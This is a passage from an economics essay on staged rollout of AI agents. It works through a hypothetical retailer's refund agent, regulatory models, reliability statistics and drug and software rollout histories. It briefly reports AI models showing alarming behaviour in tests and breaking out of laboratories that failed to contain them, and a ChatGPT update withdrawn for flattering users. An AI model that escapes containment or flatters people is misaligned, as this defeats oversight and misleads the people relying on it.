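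| Irreversible, 20% chance of harm | 69% | Nobody yet |
| Irreversible, 30% chance of harm | Nobody, ever | Nobody yet |

In the third row, two economists who agree about every benefit and risk would give nearly opposite advice. If laboratories can find the harm, delaying for one period is worth 0.45 and adopting at once is worth 0.38. Delaying is better whenever λ exceeds about 37%. In the last row, people who can learn only by use never adopt the technology, even though it is probably harmless, because they would have to risk too much harm to find out.

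### What a wait can teach

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. People can learn about some flaws during a pause, but not all.

According to Gans, laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way after release, as drugs and building materials mostly do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response. The retailer could run last year's refund requests through its agent without paying anyone and discover that the agent refunds an order twice when the customer writes twice. This test would not show how fraudsters will write once they know an agent is reading.

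Some harms have appeared only after years of widespread use. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of the chemist Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant freon. Governments restricted them only after lead had damaged people's health and chemicals like freon had damaged the ozone layer. Relying on widespread use to reveal harms is therefore dangerous, because lead was already in the air of cities by the time governments acted. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them.

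Evidence from AI agents supports both sides. Many companies told VentureBeat that AI features had passed their tests and then failed customers, so delaying release to run more of the same tests would have found few of those faults. But OpenAI and Anthropic discovered some of their models' most alarming behaviour during tests. The resulting break-ins showed that testing can also damage trust if the laboratory does not contain the models it is testing.

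How much people learn by waiting also depends on what they do with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer of the most advanced AI that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) In Gan's scenario, a developer that paused research and gave all its computing power to customers would need about 16 months to learn enough to halve the danger that later models cause a permanent loss of human control over AI. If it instead moved the computing power from research on stronger models to safety research, it would need less than four months.

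These figures come from forecasters' judgments, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, a regulator that allows a year's delay cannot also guarantee the scenario's limit on risk. The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its managers postpone the launch for a year but assign nobody to test the agent, they should expect λ to be close to zero.

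A company that waits learns how good next year's AI models are, but much less about itself. In Tewari's model, a firm can build its skill in choosing tasks, preparing data and handling exceptions only by running a pilot or a full deployment. The retailer can read about a better AI model in the news, but it has to discover for itself that its warehouse records returns two days late.

A company can also wait and learn from other companies' failures. Society is still learning from use in that case, because another company has to deploy agents first. If a regulator tells every retailer to wait for evidence from the others, none of them will produce any.

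In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide for each algorithm whether the developer may release it at once or must first test it in a sandbox. The regulator would then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot see what the developer believes.

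### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. In the model, people learn more about a technology when they use more of it, and also when more time passes with use at the same scale. The two can interact. For example, an odd pattern in last month's refunds may mean nothing until a researcher describes a new kind of fraud, and some side effects may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for years.

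In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company chooses how fast to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm to others or stand to gain more from success. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path the company might take. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator needs only an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes with the evidence. The company can do as it likes below the cap without paying anything, but it may not exceed the cap.

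The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, knowing only what it knows now. As an invented example, suppose it lets agents handle 10% of an industry's refunds this year. It might raise the cap to 40% if the year goes well, or keep it at 10% if use or laboratory work reveals something worrying. The cap never falls, because in the model nobody can undo the scale already reached.

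Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy robust if it guarantees the best result in the worst case, where the worst case is taken over everything the company might privately learn and every degree of eagerness their model allows. Their first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is robust. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better for the regulator than controlling the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees that much because a company that is more eager than society will stay below the cap only if it has a strong reason, such as private bad news, and society then benefits from its caution too.

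A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later, meaning that whatever has happened so far, no other policy from that point on would do at least as well against every kind of company and better against some. A promise to lift all limits in 2028 regardless of the evidence would fail this test, because the regulator would want to break it after bad news. Companies can often guess this and may behave differently now to influence the later rules. The second theorem is that, with finitely many possible levels of scale, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent.

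The assumption of finitely many levels is harmless because refund limits are set in whole cents. Other assumptions matter more for AI agents.

| What both theorems assume | How well it fits the retailer's agent |
|---|---|
| The technology is either good or bad, and more of it is always better or always worse | Poorly. The agent may be good at small refunds and bad at changing accounts. |
| Nobody can reduce the scale | Poorly. The retailer can switch the agent off. |
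| The company is at least as eager as society | Usually. But a retailer afraid of bad publicity may be too cautious. |
| The company knows at least as much as the regulator | Partly. A regulator that collects reports from every retailer may know more. |
| The regulator can see the scale and enforce the cap | Fairly well for the number of refunds, less well for how much freedom the agent has. |

The assumption about eagerness is probably the most important. A cap can slow a company that cares too little about harm, but it cannot speed up one that is waiting for its rivals to make the first mistakes. The theorems also concern the worst case, so a regulator that is confident about how companies behave might do better on average with a different rule.

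Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that people can fix a harmful technology over time, but larger deployments are harder to fix. The same kind of cap is still the best policy, and regulators have an extra reason to set it low at first, though Koh and Sanguanmoo do not specify a level. In their June 2026 version, seven weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight. Their reason was that more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

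### When trust is what cannot be restored

Society can get stuck with a harmful technology if adoption is irreversible, or go without a useful one if trust is lost. Both risks are reasons for care at the start, but they have different implications for waiting. A retailer that never launches its agent for fear of losing customers' trust ends up with no agent and no later earnings from one, which is the same position a φ of 1 would have left it in.

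Gans's reversible case can be adapted to show how much lost trust matters. In the original, people who discover harm give up the technology and lose nothing more, because it was bad. Suppose instead that the company can repair it, so that the repaired version brings the full benefit of 1 in the second period if users come back. With φ as the share of that benefit lost, full adoption is worth

(1 − 4μ) + 0.9(1 − μφ).

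Full adoption is worthwhile up to a harm probability of about 0.48 if everyone returns after a repair, and up to 0.39, as before, if nobody does. Permanent loss of trust therefore makes quick adoption less attractive, but full adoption is still better than none up to the lower limit, because in this version people can find the harm only through use.

The retailer can add learning by waiting to its own example in the same way. Let λ be the chance that a year of testing finds the flaw, if there is one, without any bad publicity. The retailer then repairs the agent and launches it. Waiting earns nothing in the first year and leaves a 0.2 × (1 − λ) chance of a public failure, so in millions of dollars it is worth

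100 − 20(1 − λ)φ.

| φ | Launch | Pilot | Wait, if λ is 50% | Wait, if λ is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 102.0 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| 0.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 94.0 | 99.4 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 90.0 | 99.0 |

Even if a public failure would drive customers away forever, waiting is better than the pilot only if it finds more than about 90.5% of flaws (λ > 0.905). The pilot already prevents 85.5% of the public failures that a flaw would cause, and the $1 million it earns in the meantime is worth as much as preventing another 5%. At a φ of 0.6, waiting would have to find about 94% of flaws to be better. Below a φ of about 0.34, even a year of perfect testing is worse than the pilot.

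The result depends on what share of the flaws found in the pilot become public, which the example assumes is one in ten. If half of them did, the required λ at a φ of 1 would fall from 0.905 to about 0.53. India's experience with the HPV vaccine shows that even a small pilot can make the news.

Instead of waiting a year, the retailer could also spend one month running old refund requests through the agent. Suppose this finds 60% of flaws. The delay costs about $0.8 million in first-year earnings, and launching afterwards is worth about 109.2 − 8φ. That is better than the pilot or a year's wait at every value in the table, and better than launching at once if φ is above about 0.07. The 60% is invented, but a short test with a reasonable chance of finding a flaw is worth running even if most of the lost trust would return.

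These calculations treat the loss of trust as a single deduction from later earnings, but a public failure can also stop the learning that would have helped the retailer regain trust sooner. To be 95% confident that a repaired agent makes fewer than one serious error per 1,000 refunds, the retailer would need about 3,000 refunds in a row without one. At 20,000 refunds a week, that would take about a day. If only 100 customers a week still accept the agent, it would take seven months, and if none do, the retailer can't learn from use whether the repair worked. It would then have to learn by waiting, with tests that don't need willing customers, such as having the agent draft refunds that employees compare with their own decisions.

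No published model seems to combine permanent loss of trust with both learning from use and learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes both kinds of learning but no users who can leave. Frick and Ishii's model includes both, but its customers are always right to refuse a product after a failure. Gan models danger from running and developing AI but does not include a public whose trust a developer could lose.

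A model that combined them would need to include how quickly the chance of finding a flaw rises with use, compared with the chance that outsiders hear about it. If both rise in proportion, a smaller deployment only postpones the same risk. But if a closely watched pilot finds most flaws within a few hundred cases, while outsiders notice only after thousands, starting small is much safer. Companies could measure this by recording, for each serious flaw, how many cases the agent had handled when staff found it and how many when the first outsider did.

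## Choosing the stages, the tests for moving on and the rules for stopping

Until companies publish such records, the retailer cannot calculate the best size for a pilot. It still has to decide what its refund agent may do first, how good the results must be before the agent does more, and what would make the retailer stop.

### What to widen first

The retailer can widen the deployment by serving more customers, raising the refund limit, giving the agent new permissions such as changing an address, or no longer requiring an employee's approval. It should make one change at a time where possible. If it doubles the limit and opens the agent to every customer in the same week, and errors then rise, it won't know which change to undo.

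A sensible first stage is to have the agent handle requests from all kinds of customers while employees still approve every refund. This tests the agent on the full range of requests, and employees can catch its mistakes before customers see them. Next, the retailer can let the agent issue small refunds without approval, and later larger ones. Account changes come last, because if the agent shows a customer's address to the wrong person, the retailer cannot undo it.

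Reversible actions belong at the start because the retailer learns almost as much from them and loses much less when the agent makes a mistake. An agent that misreads the returns policy will misread it for a $30 kettle as well as for a $900 laptop. Small errors can still add up to a scandal, so the early stages also need a daily cap. A limit of 100 refunds a day, each of at most $50, keeps the maximum daily loss to $5,000.

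Published frameworks for agents suggest a similar order. *CAGE-1* (2026) starts with an agent in a sandbox with no sensitive data and ends with one that carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring. It recommends that most companies begin with agents that only look up information or prepare actions for a person to approve. *Separating Capability from Permission* expects most real applications to stay within the lowest three of its five levels. At the third level, the agent acts under the supervision of people who can interrupt it or reverse its actions.

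A company can phase out human approval gradually. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements, which a company can set separately for each task and tool. A person approves each action beforehand, reviews it afterwards, or steps in only when a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible action. The retailer could use all three by requiring approval for account changes, reviewing small refunds the next day, and stopping any refund to a card the customer added that morning. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) likewise tracks autonomy skill by skill, so a good record on refunds would not earn an agent the freedom to change accounts.

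### A sample plan

Before the first stage, the retailer has to define a serious error, which here means paying the wrong person, paying twice, or getting the amount wrong by more than $20. All the figures in the plan are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Refunds a week | Length | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft refunds for randomly chosen customers, with an employee approving each | 500 | 2 weeks | At most 3 serious errors in 1,000 |
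| 2 | Pay refunds of up to $50 alone | 500 | 6 weeks | At most 6 in 3,000 |
| 3 | The same, for more customers | 2,500 | 6 weeks | At most 6 in 3,000 checked |
| 4 | Pay refunds of up to $500 alone | 2,500 | 6 weeks | At most 6 in 3,000 checked |
| 5 | The same, for everyone | 5,000, doubling every two weeks to 20,000 | Open-ended | Weekly checks continue |

In stages 2 to 4, employees check 500 refunds a week. That is every refund in stage 2 and a random sample in stages 3 and 4. Account changes go through their own stages, starting with drafts.

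The limits on errors are based on the two agents the managers imagined before their first pilot. In stage 1, a sound agent that errs once in 1,000 refunds would pass 98% of the time, and a flawed one that errs once in 100 would pass about 1% of the time. The later gates can also catch a milder flaw. An agent that errs once in 300 refunds would pass one of them 13% of the time, compared with 97% for the sound agent.

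If the retailer allowed no errors in 3,000 refunds, the sound agent would pass only 5% of the time. Either the retailer would nearly always reject a good agent, or its employees would learn to call serious errors minor.

Stages 2 to 4 last six weeks because some problems depend more on elapsed time than on the number of refunds. Fraudsters need time to discover that the agent pays out easily, and a customer may notice a missing refund only when her card statement arrives. In stage 1, the danger is that employees approve drafts without reading them. The retailer can measure this by including some drafts it knows are wrong and counting how many the employees catch.

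Every stage costs money. In the earlier calculation, a full launch earned $10 million in its first year, so a six-week stage that earned nothing would cost about $1.2 million. A public failure would destroy a share φ of the $100 million that comes later, where φ is the persistence of trust loss. With φ at 0.4, the stage pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a public failure by about 3 percentage points. With φ at 0.08, it would have to lower that chance by about 14 points, and the retailer would do better to merge some stages.

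### What a clean record proves

The gates allow a few ordinary errors, but the retailer does not want any worse ones, such as showing one customer's details to another. It also needs to know how much a clean record proves.

A flaw that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs, since the probability of it not appearing is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Drug-safety specialists use the same arithmetic in reverse and call it the rule of three. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if none of n patients suffers a given harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

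After 3,000 clean refunds, the retailer can thus be fairly confident that the agent exposes customers' details less than 0.1% of the time. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 exposures in a million refunds, which the agent would handle in 50 weeks at full scale. The rule gives much weaker limits for subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 refunds involved gift cards, the limit for gift cards is 5%.

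The managers probably care more about whether the next stage will also be clean. Suppose they begin with no opinion about the agent's failure probability q and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are clean as well is

∫(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dq / ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If the next stage is as large as all past experience, the chance is about one half. If it is ten times larger, the chance is about 9%. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived almost the same formula for software that runs continuously. After a failure-free period t₀, it gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further period t.

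If the retailer believed this formula and wanted a 90% chance of a clean next stage, each stage could add only a ninth to the total number of refunds handled so far. It would need more than 50 stages to get from 3,000 refunds to a million.

A uniform prior is far too gloomy for an agent that has already passed laboratory tests, since it treats a failure rate above 50% as an even bet. But a more confident prior needs a justification, because it can end up doing most of the work. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask an assessor for only one number, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. They then assume the worst about everything else. If the next stage is k times as large as past experience, the chance that it will be clean is at least the smallest value of

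[P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x, the probability that a faulty system would have survived this long, can be anything from 0 to 1. The table gives the P that an assessor needs before any of the clean operation has taken place.

| Size of next stage relative to past experience | For 90% confidence that it will be clean | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 94% |
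| Twice as large | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| Five times as large | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times as large | 86% | 93% | 99% |

If the next stage is the same size as the current one, a clean record raises an assessor's confidence from 82% to 95%. If the next stage is ten times larger, the assessor has to start at 93% to reach 95%, so confidence in a big jump comes almost entirely from what the company believed before it started.

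Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a high P for a complex self-driving car that relies on machine learning, but they consider a high P more plausible for a simple, separate safety system. The same doubt applies to an agent built on a language model. The retailer can add a separate safety system by having its payment software refuse a second refund on the same order, whatever the agent requests. A few lines of ordinary code might well contain no fault, and then the retailer doesn't have to prove that the agent will never try to pay twice.

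Aircraft makers face the same gap between tests and use. A new type may make about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights when *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) was published. No test programme could support a prediction over that many flights. The paper argues that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months of operating a small fleet, whose record then supports operating a larger fleet for the next six months.

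This reasoning depends on how many times the agent has been used, not how long it has been deployed. Suppose 3,000 refunds without a failure justify 15,000 more. At 500 refunds a week, the retailer has 30 weeks before it needs to reconsider, but at 20,000 a week it has about five days.

### How a gate can mislead

All of these calculations assume that each run succeeds or fails independently. But every copy of the refund agent uses the same model, instructions and data, so many may fail at once. Suppose the agent gets every refund wrong on one day in 1,000, when the service that supplies exchange rates breaks down. Its long-run error rate is 1 in 1,000, the same as the sound agent's. But a pilot of 3,000 refunds spread over 30 days has only a 3% chance of including such a day. At full scale, that day would produce nearly 2,900 wrong refunds and quite possibly press coverage. The retailer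 could improve its chance of catching the problem by running the pilot for more days, but not by handling more refunds per day. It could also simply switch off the exchange-rate service during a test and see what the agent does.

Pilot users also tend to be easier to serve than later ones. Forrester's *Please test your AI agents like at all* recommends a representative sample of users, but then suggests recruiting volunteers or hand-picked "champions", who are unlikely to be representative. Suppose 1% of all refund requests are fraudulent and the agent pays one in ten of those, so that it wrongly pays 1 in 1,000 requests. If only 0.1% of the volunteers' requests are fraudulent, it wrongly pays 1 in 10,000 of theirs, and a pilot of 3,000 requests will probably include no such errors. The retailer can reduce this bias by choosing its pilot customers at random.

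A model update can make the whole record out of date. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) estimated how much old evidence is worth after a change. In their example, an assessor wants to show that a self-driving car with a clean winter record is safe in summer, and is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On their cautious assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The car itself stayed the same in that example, whereas a retailer whose supplier swaps in a new model has less reason to be 90% sure that nothing got worse, so its old record is probably worth even less.

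Repeating every stage after every update would be too expensive, a point *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes about road tests. A cheaper rule is to keep the old model in use while the new one drafts a few thousand refunds alongside it, then give the new one a small share of the real payments. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for agents that write software, goes further by automatically lowering an agent's autonomy if its results fall below the required level, for example after an upgrade.

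A team that keeps trying will eventually pass. The agent that errs once in 300 refunds has a 13% chance of passing one of the later gates. If its developers change a few instructions after each failure without improving it, it has a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The retailer should therefore limit the number of attempts, use new cases each time, and keep a record of every failure where the person who approves the next stage will see it.

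Tests before launch can mislead for all these reasons. Among Plumb's respondents whose organisations run such tests, 61% had seen a tested AI feature fail customers. In an earlier survey summarised by Machine Learning Times, 50% of organisations had seen this happen, and a quarter had seen it more than once.

The share of tested agents that fail could be much lower than 61%. An organisation with 28 agents, the average in Jitterbit's survey, would have a 61% chance of at least one such failure if each agent had only a 3.3% chance. But companies can report only the failures they noticed, and nobody knows how many agents the respondents had. The 61% figure is good evidence that passing a test should not be enough to remove human approval, but the retailer can't use it to estimate the risk from its own agent.

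### Deciding in advance when to stop

Vaccine researchers had to plan for a rare failure after RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The United States licensed the vaccine in 1998, and within about a year doctors linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999.

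Merck was developing a rival vaccine and had to show that this one did not do the same. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes Merck's trial of about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. A monitoring board compared the number of cases in the two groups and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccinated group crossed a boundary that Merck had fixed in advance. To succeed, the trial also had to finish with a 95% confidence interval that ruled out a more than tenfold increase in risk. If 60,000 infants were not enough for that, Merck would add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000.

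Merck simulated the stopping rules before using them. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of stopping the trial. One that raised the risk at least sixfold would almost certainly have stopped it, and one with RotaShield's pattern of harm had an 85% to 91% chance of doing so. In the real trial, the risk was similar in both groups.

The board reviewed the results repeatedly, and Merck deliberately made no statistical adjustment for this. Repeated reviews make a false alarm more likely, which is acceptable when an alarm leads to a pause. But a false pass is much worse, and it becomes more likely if the test for moving to the next stage is repeated. The retailer can therefore check every day for reasons to stop, but should test whether to expand only on the date it has set.

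For example, the retailer could stop letting the agent pay refunds on its own if employees find four serious errors among the 500 refunds they check in a week. A sound agent would have about a 3% chance of triggering this rule by accident over the 18 weeks of stages 2 to 4. An agent that makes a serious error in one of every 100 refunds would have a 74% chance of triggering it in the first week and a 93% chance within two weeks. The rule would react too slowly to a fault that affects every customer at once, so the retailer also needs triggers that work immediately, such as one exposure of a customer's data or the same mistake with 20 customers in a day.

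Any supervisor in customer service should be able to pause the agent without asking permission or being blamed for a false alarm. Restarting it should take longer and require the agreement of someone who does not run the project. Similarly, the system in *The Digital Apprentice* lowers an agent's autonomy automatically when quality falls, but raises it only with both evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person.

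A halt must also return the company to a state it knows is safe. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that employees trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The retailer's safe state is to have employees approve every refund, so it must keep enough people who know how to do this, and it should rehearse the switch before stage 2.

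The retailer should also write its disclosure rule before launch, before any failure has embarrassed it. It might promise to tell affected customers within a day what happened, and to publish the number of cases, the cause and the correction within a week. Merck's trial sites had to report a suspected case within 24 hours. The trust-repair experiments support including an explanation, and Cruise's experience shows the danger of leaving out the worst part.

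Before a restart, the retailer should reproduce the fault, show that the repaired agent handles the same cases correctly, and repeat the previous stage from the beginning, even after a one-line correction. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time without trouble.

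Later repairs also tend to improve reliability less. In one analysis of tests of a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much testing, because the common faults had been found first. If the agent still fails at the $500 limit after several repairs, the retailer may do better to leave the limit at $50 than to pay for another attempt.

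How far a single failure should set the agent back depends on what the retailer believed about the agent beforehand. In the simplest version of Bishop and colleagues' model, one mishap destroys all confidence, because that confidence rested on the hope that there was no fault. They defend this for a product's early days and mention a manufacturer's fear that any early accident could turn the public against a new model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which does not require test results to be independent, allows high confidence despite some failures. In its example, an assessor who has seen some failures can still become almost certain, after enough driving, that a self-driving car is as safe as an average human driver. The retailer could apply the strict rule to data exposures and the more lenient one to wrong amounts.

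### What staging has achieved elsewhere

Drug companies have long worked in stages, testing a new drug on a few people and then on larger groups, and they need a regulator's approval to sell it. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed six decades of studies and found that about 80% to 91% of drugs that entered human trials never reached approval. Some of these researchers campaign against animal testing and use the figure to argue that it predicts results in humans poorly, but other estimates are similar. Biological problems such as poor safety or effectiveness accounted for 77% of the failures, while companies dropped some other drugs for commercial reasons. The stages evidently do stop products. If every agent that a company tests goes on to full deployment, its tests for moving on may have no effect on its decisions.

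Drug trials still miss harms, and regulators expect them to. In *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline on drugs for long-term use, ICH anticipates that about 1,500 people will have received a drug before approval, and it does not expect the trials to describe harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Brennan's *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (2017) covers 222 drugs that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010. New safety problems later led to official action on 32% of them, usually a warning, and companies withdrew only three.

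Drugs that regulators approved under an accelerated procedure, or close to their deadline, had more of these problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved under the same procedure. Of these, 69% later needed a safety action, half of those within 2.2 years of approval. This is weaker evidence against fast approval than it looks, because the second study counted milder warnings than the first and cancer drugs are often toxic. Cancer patients may also have good reason to accept more risk to get a drug sooner.

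Rotavirus vaccines show that each larger stage can reveal a rarer harm. Large trials of the two vaccines that replaced RotaShield ruled out a risk of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, as high as 1 in 10,000. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that wider use then revealed 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries. India licensed its own rotavirus vaccine in 2014 after trials too small to assess this risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that researchers looked for cases while three states introduced the vaccine, and found no increase.

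Caution also had a downside. After RotaShield's withdrawal, companies needed eight more years of research before new vaccines reached the market, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. Rotavirus still kills about 215,000 young children a year. In countries with many of those deaths, even a vaccine with RotaShield's risk might have saved far more children than it harmed.

Software companies often release a new version to a few users first. The security company CrowdStrike did this with new versions of its program, but it sent certain other files to all its customers at once. In July 2024 one of those files was faulty and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A checking tool had wrongly passed the file, and the company had also been reassured by earlier files that caused no trouble. The fault crashed machines almost immediately, so even a release to a few hundred computers would probably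 have revealed it. CrowdStrike then began releasing these files in stages too.

Knight Capital released its code in stages, installing it on a few servers at a time over several days, though a technician missed one of the eight. But nobody used the new function until the morning of the disaster, so the stages produced no evidence of whether it worked. Similarly, running a refund agent for six weeks doesn't test how it handles refunds if no customer asks for one.

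The record for AI models is harder to interpret. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use its text generator GPT-2 for disinformation, so it published four versions of increasing size between February and November. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Outsiders had also built a comparable model by August, which limited how much OpenAI's schedule could achieve.

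In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had passed its tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. The small early release didn't reveal the fault because users' approval was the wrong way to measure it. The retailer could make the same mistake by judging its agent on customer satisfaction, since customers will be pleased to get refunds they aren't owed.

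Many people also choose to give agents more freedom gradually, without a formal plan, as Anthropic found among users of its coding agent. This shows that gradual expansion is practical, but Anthropic did not compare these users with similar people who gave the agent full freedom on the first day, so its data cannot show whether going gradually prevented any failures.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment on staging. The drug trials and CrowdStrike's crash are good evidence that stages catch common and obvious faults before they do much damage, but much weaker evidence that a small stage will find rare faults or faults that nobody is measuring.

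### Rare harms and larger jumps

Some safety engineers object that an early stage without mishaps is a poor reason to begin a larger one. Safe Autonomy's *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that expanding road tests because earlier driving was mishap-free exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased software updates have the same problem. It suggests basing expansion on the safety case instead.

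If the refund agent has a flaw that causes an error once in 100,000 refunds, a stage of 3,000 refunds has a 3% chance of revealing it. At full scale, the error will occur about every five weeks. No stage of practical size is likely to reveal the flaw before full deployment, so the retailer can only limit the damage, by noticing the first error quickly and being able to prevent a second. It should keep checking refunds after the last gate instead of treating full deployment as proof that the agent is safe.

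The objection is strongest where the first failure is very harmful. A customer who receives the wrong refund can usually get the right one within days, so learning from small refunds is fair to her if the retailer pays for its mistakes. For account changes, the retailer should be able to explain in writing what would stop the agent from sending a customer's address to the wrong person. A run of cases without errors should not replace that explanation.

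Deploying agents slowly may also make later changes larger. While the retailer spends 20 weeks on its stages, AI companies release better models, and the gap that Anthropic calls a deployment overhang can grow. If the retailer then replaces an old model that has a $50 limit with a new one that has a $500 limit, it changes more at once than if it had moved faster.

An example from Bishop and colleagues is a good argument against using a few long stages. A company runs five self-driving vehicles for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The period for which it can be 95% confident of no mishap drops to 10 months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the period never falls below 15.4 months. Raising the rate in two steps therefore gives the company more time to react.

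The retailer can also test a new model before giving it permission to issue refunds. As soon as a better model appears, the retailer can have it draft refunds for incoming requests and compare the drafts with what the current agent or an employee decided. This takes some computing and some of the employees' time, but doesn't affect customers. By the time the retailer is ready to raise the limit, it will have seen the new model's drafts for thousands of its own customers' requests.

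## Setting the pace when one company's failure hurts all

The retailer can follow its plan exactly and still lose its customers' trust because another company's agent fails. Customers who cannot tell one refund agent from another may refuse them all. Such companies have a shared reputation, so one company's failure lowers trust in all of them. Each company alone bears the burden of its caution, which also protects the others. If its rivals are careless enough, a company may decide that too little trust is left to be worth protecting.

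### Five companies with one reputation

Suppose five retailers each face the choice from the earlier calculation. A full launch earns $10 million in the first year and has a 20% chance of causing a public failure. A year's pilot earns $1 million and cuts that chance to 2.9%. Each retailer expects to earn another $100 million later, but the first public failure by any of the five destroys a share φ of that later income for all of them. A second failure does no further damage. Flaws in one retailer's agent are independent of flaws in the others', and for now φ is 1, so the lost trust never returns.

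Each company receives the later earnings only if none of the five fails. If all five run pilots, the probability that none fails is 0.971⁵, or about 0.863, and each company expects 1 + 86.3 = $87.3 million. If all five launch, the probability is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, and each expects 10 + 32.8 = $42.8 million.

Each of the five companies is about twice as well off if all run pilots as if all launch, but a company whose four rivals are launching does better by launching too. Their launches leave only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that any trust will survive, so the company would expect 1 + 41 × 0.971 ≈ $40.8 million from a pilot and 10 + 41 × 0.8 ≈ $42.8 million from launching. If its four rivals run pilots instead, it would expect $87.3 million from a pilot and $81.1 million from launching.

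| Rivals that launch | Value of a pilot ($ million) | Value of launching ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3 | 81.1 | Pilot |
| 1 | 72.1 | 68.6 | Pilot |
| 2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | Pilot |
| 3 | 49.3 | 49.8 | Launch |
| 4 | 40.8 | 42.8 | Launch |

This is a coordination problem. A company that expects its rivals to run pilots wants to run one too, and it only needs a good reason to believe they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each company would do better by launching whatever the others did, so each would be tempted to break an agreement to run pilots. One committed company is not quite enough to persuade the rest, but if two of the five commit to pilots and the others believe them, each of the other three faces at most two launching rivals and should also run a pilot.

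The problem changes when some of the trust returns. Each company would get $(101 − 13.7φ) million if all five ran pilots and $(110 − 67.2φ) million if all five launched, so the group does better with pilots if φ is above about 0.17. But a company whose rivals are all running pilots gives up $9 million by joining them and protects only $15.2φ million of its own later earnings, so it will join them only if φ is above about 0.59. Between 0.17 and 0.59, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a φ of 0.4, the rough figure for HPV vaccination in Japan, each would get $95.5 million if all ran pilots and $83.1 million if all launched, but a company that launched alone would get $98.4 million. At 0.08, the rough figure for the recent retreat from unreviewed agents, they should all launch.

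### What competition does to the value of waiting

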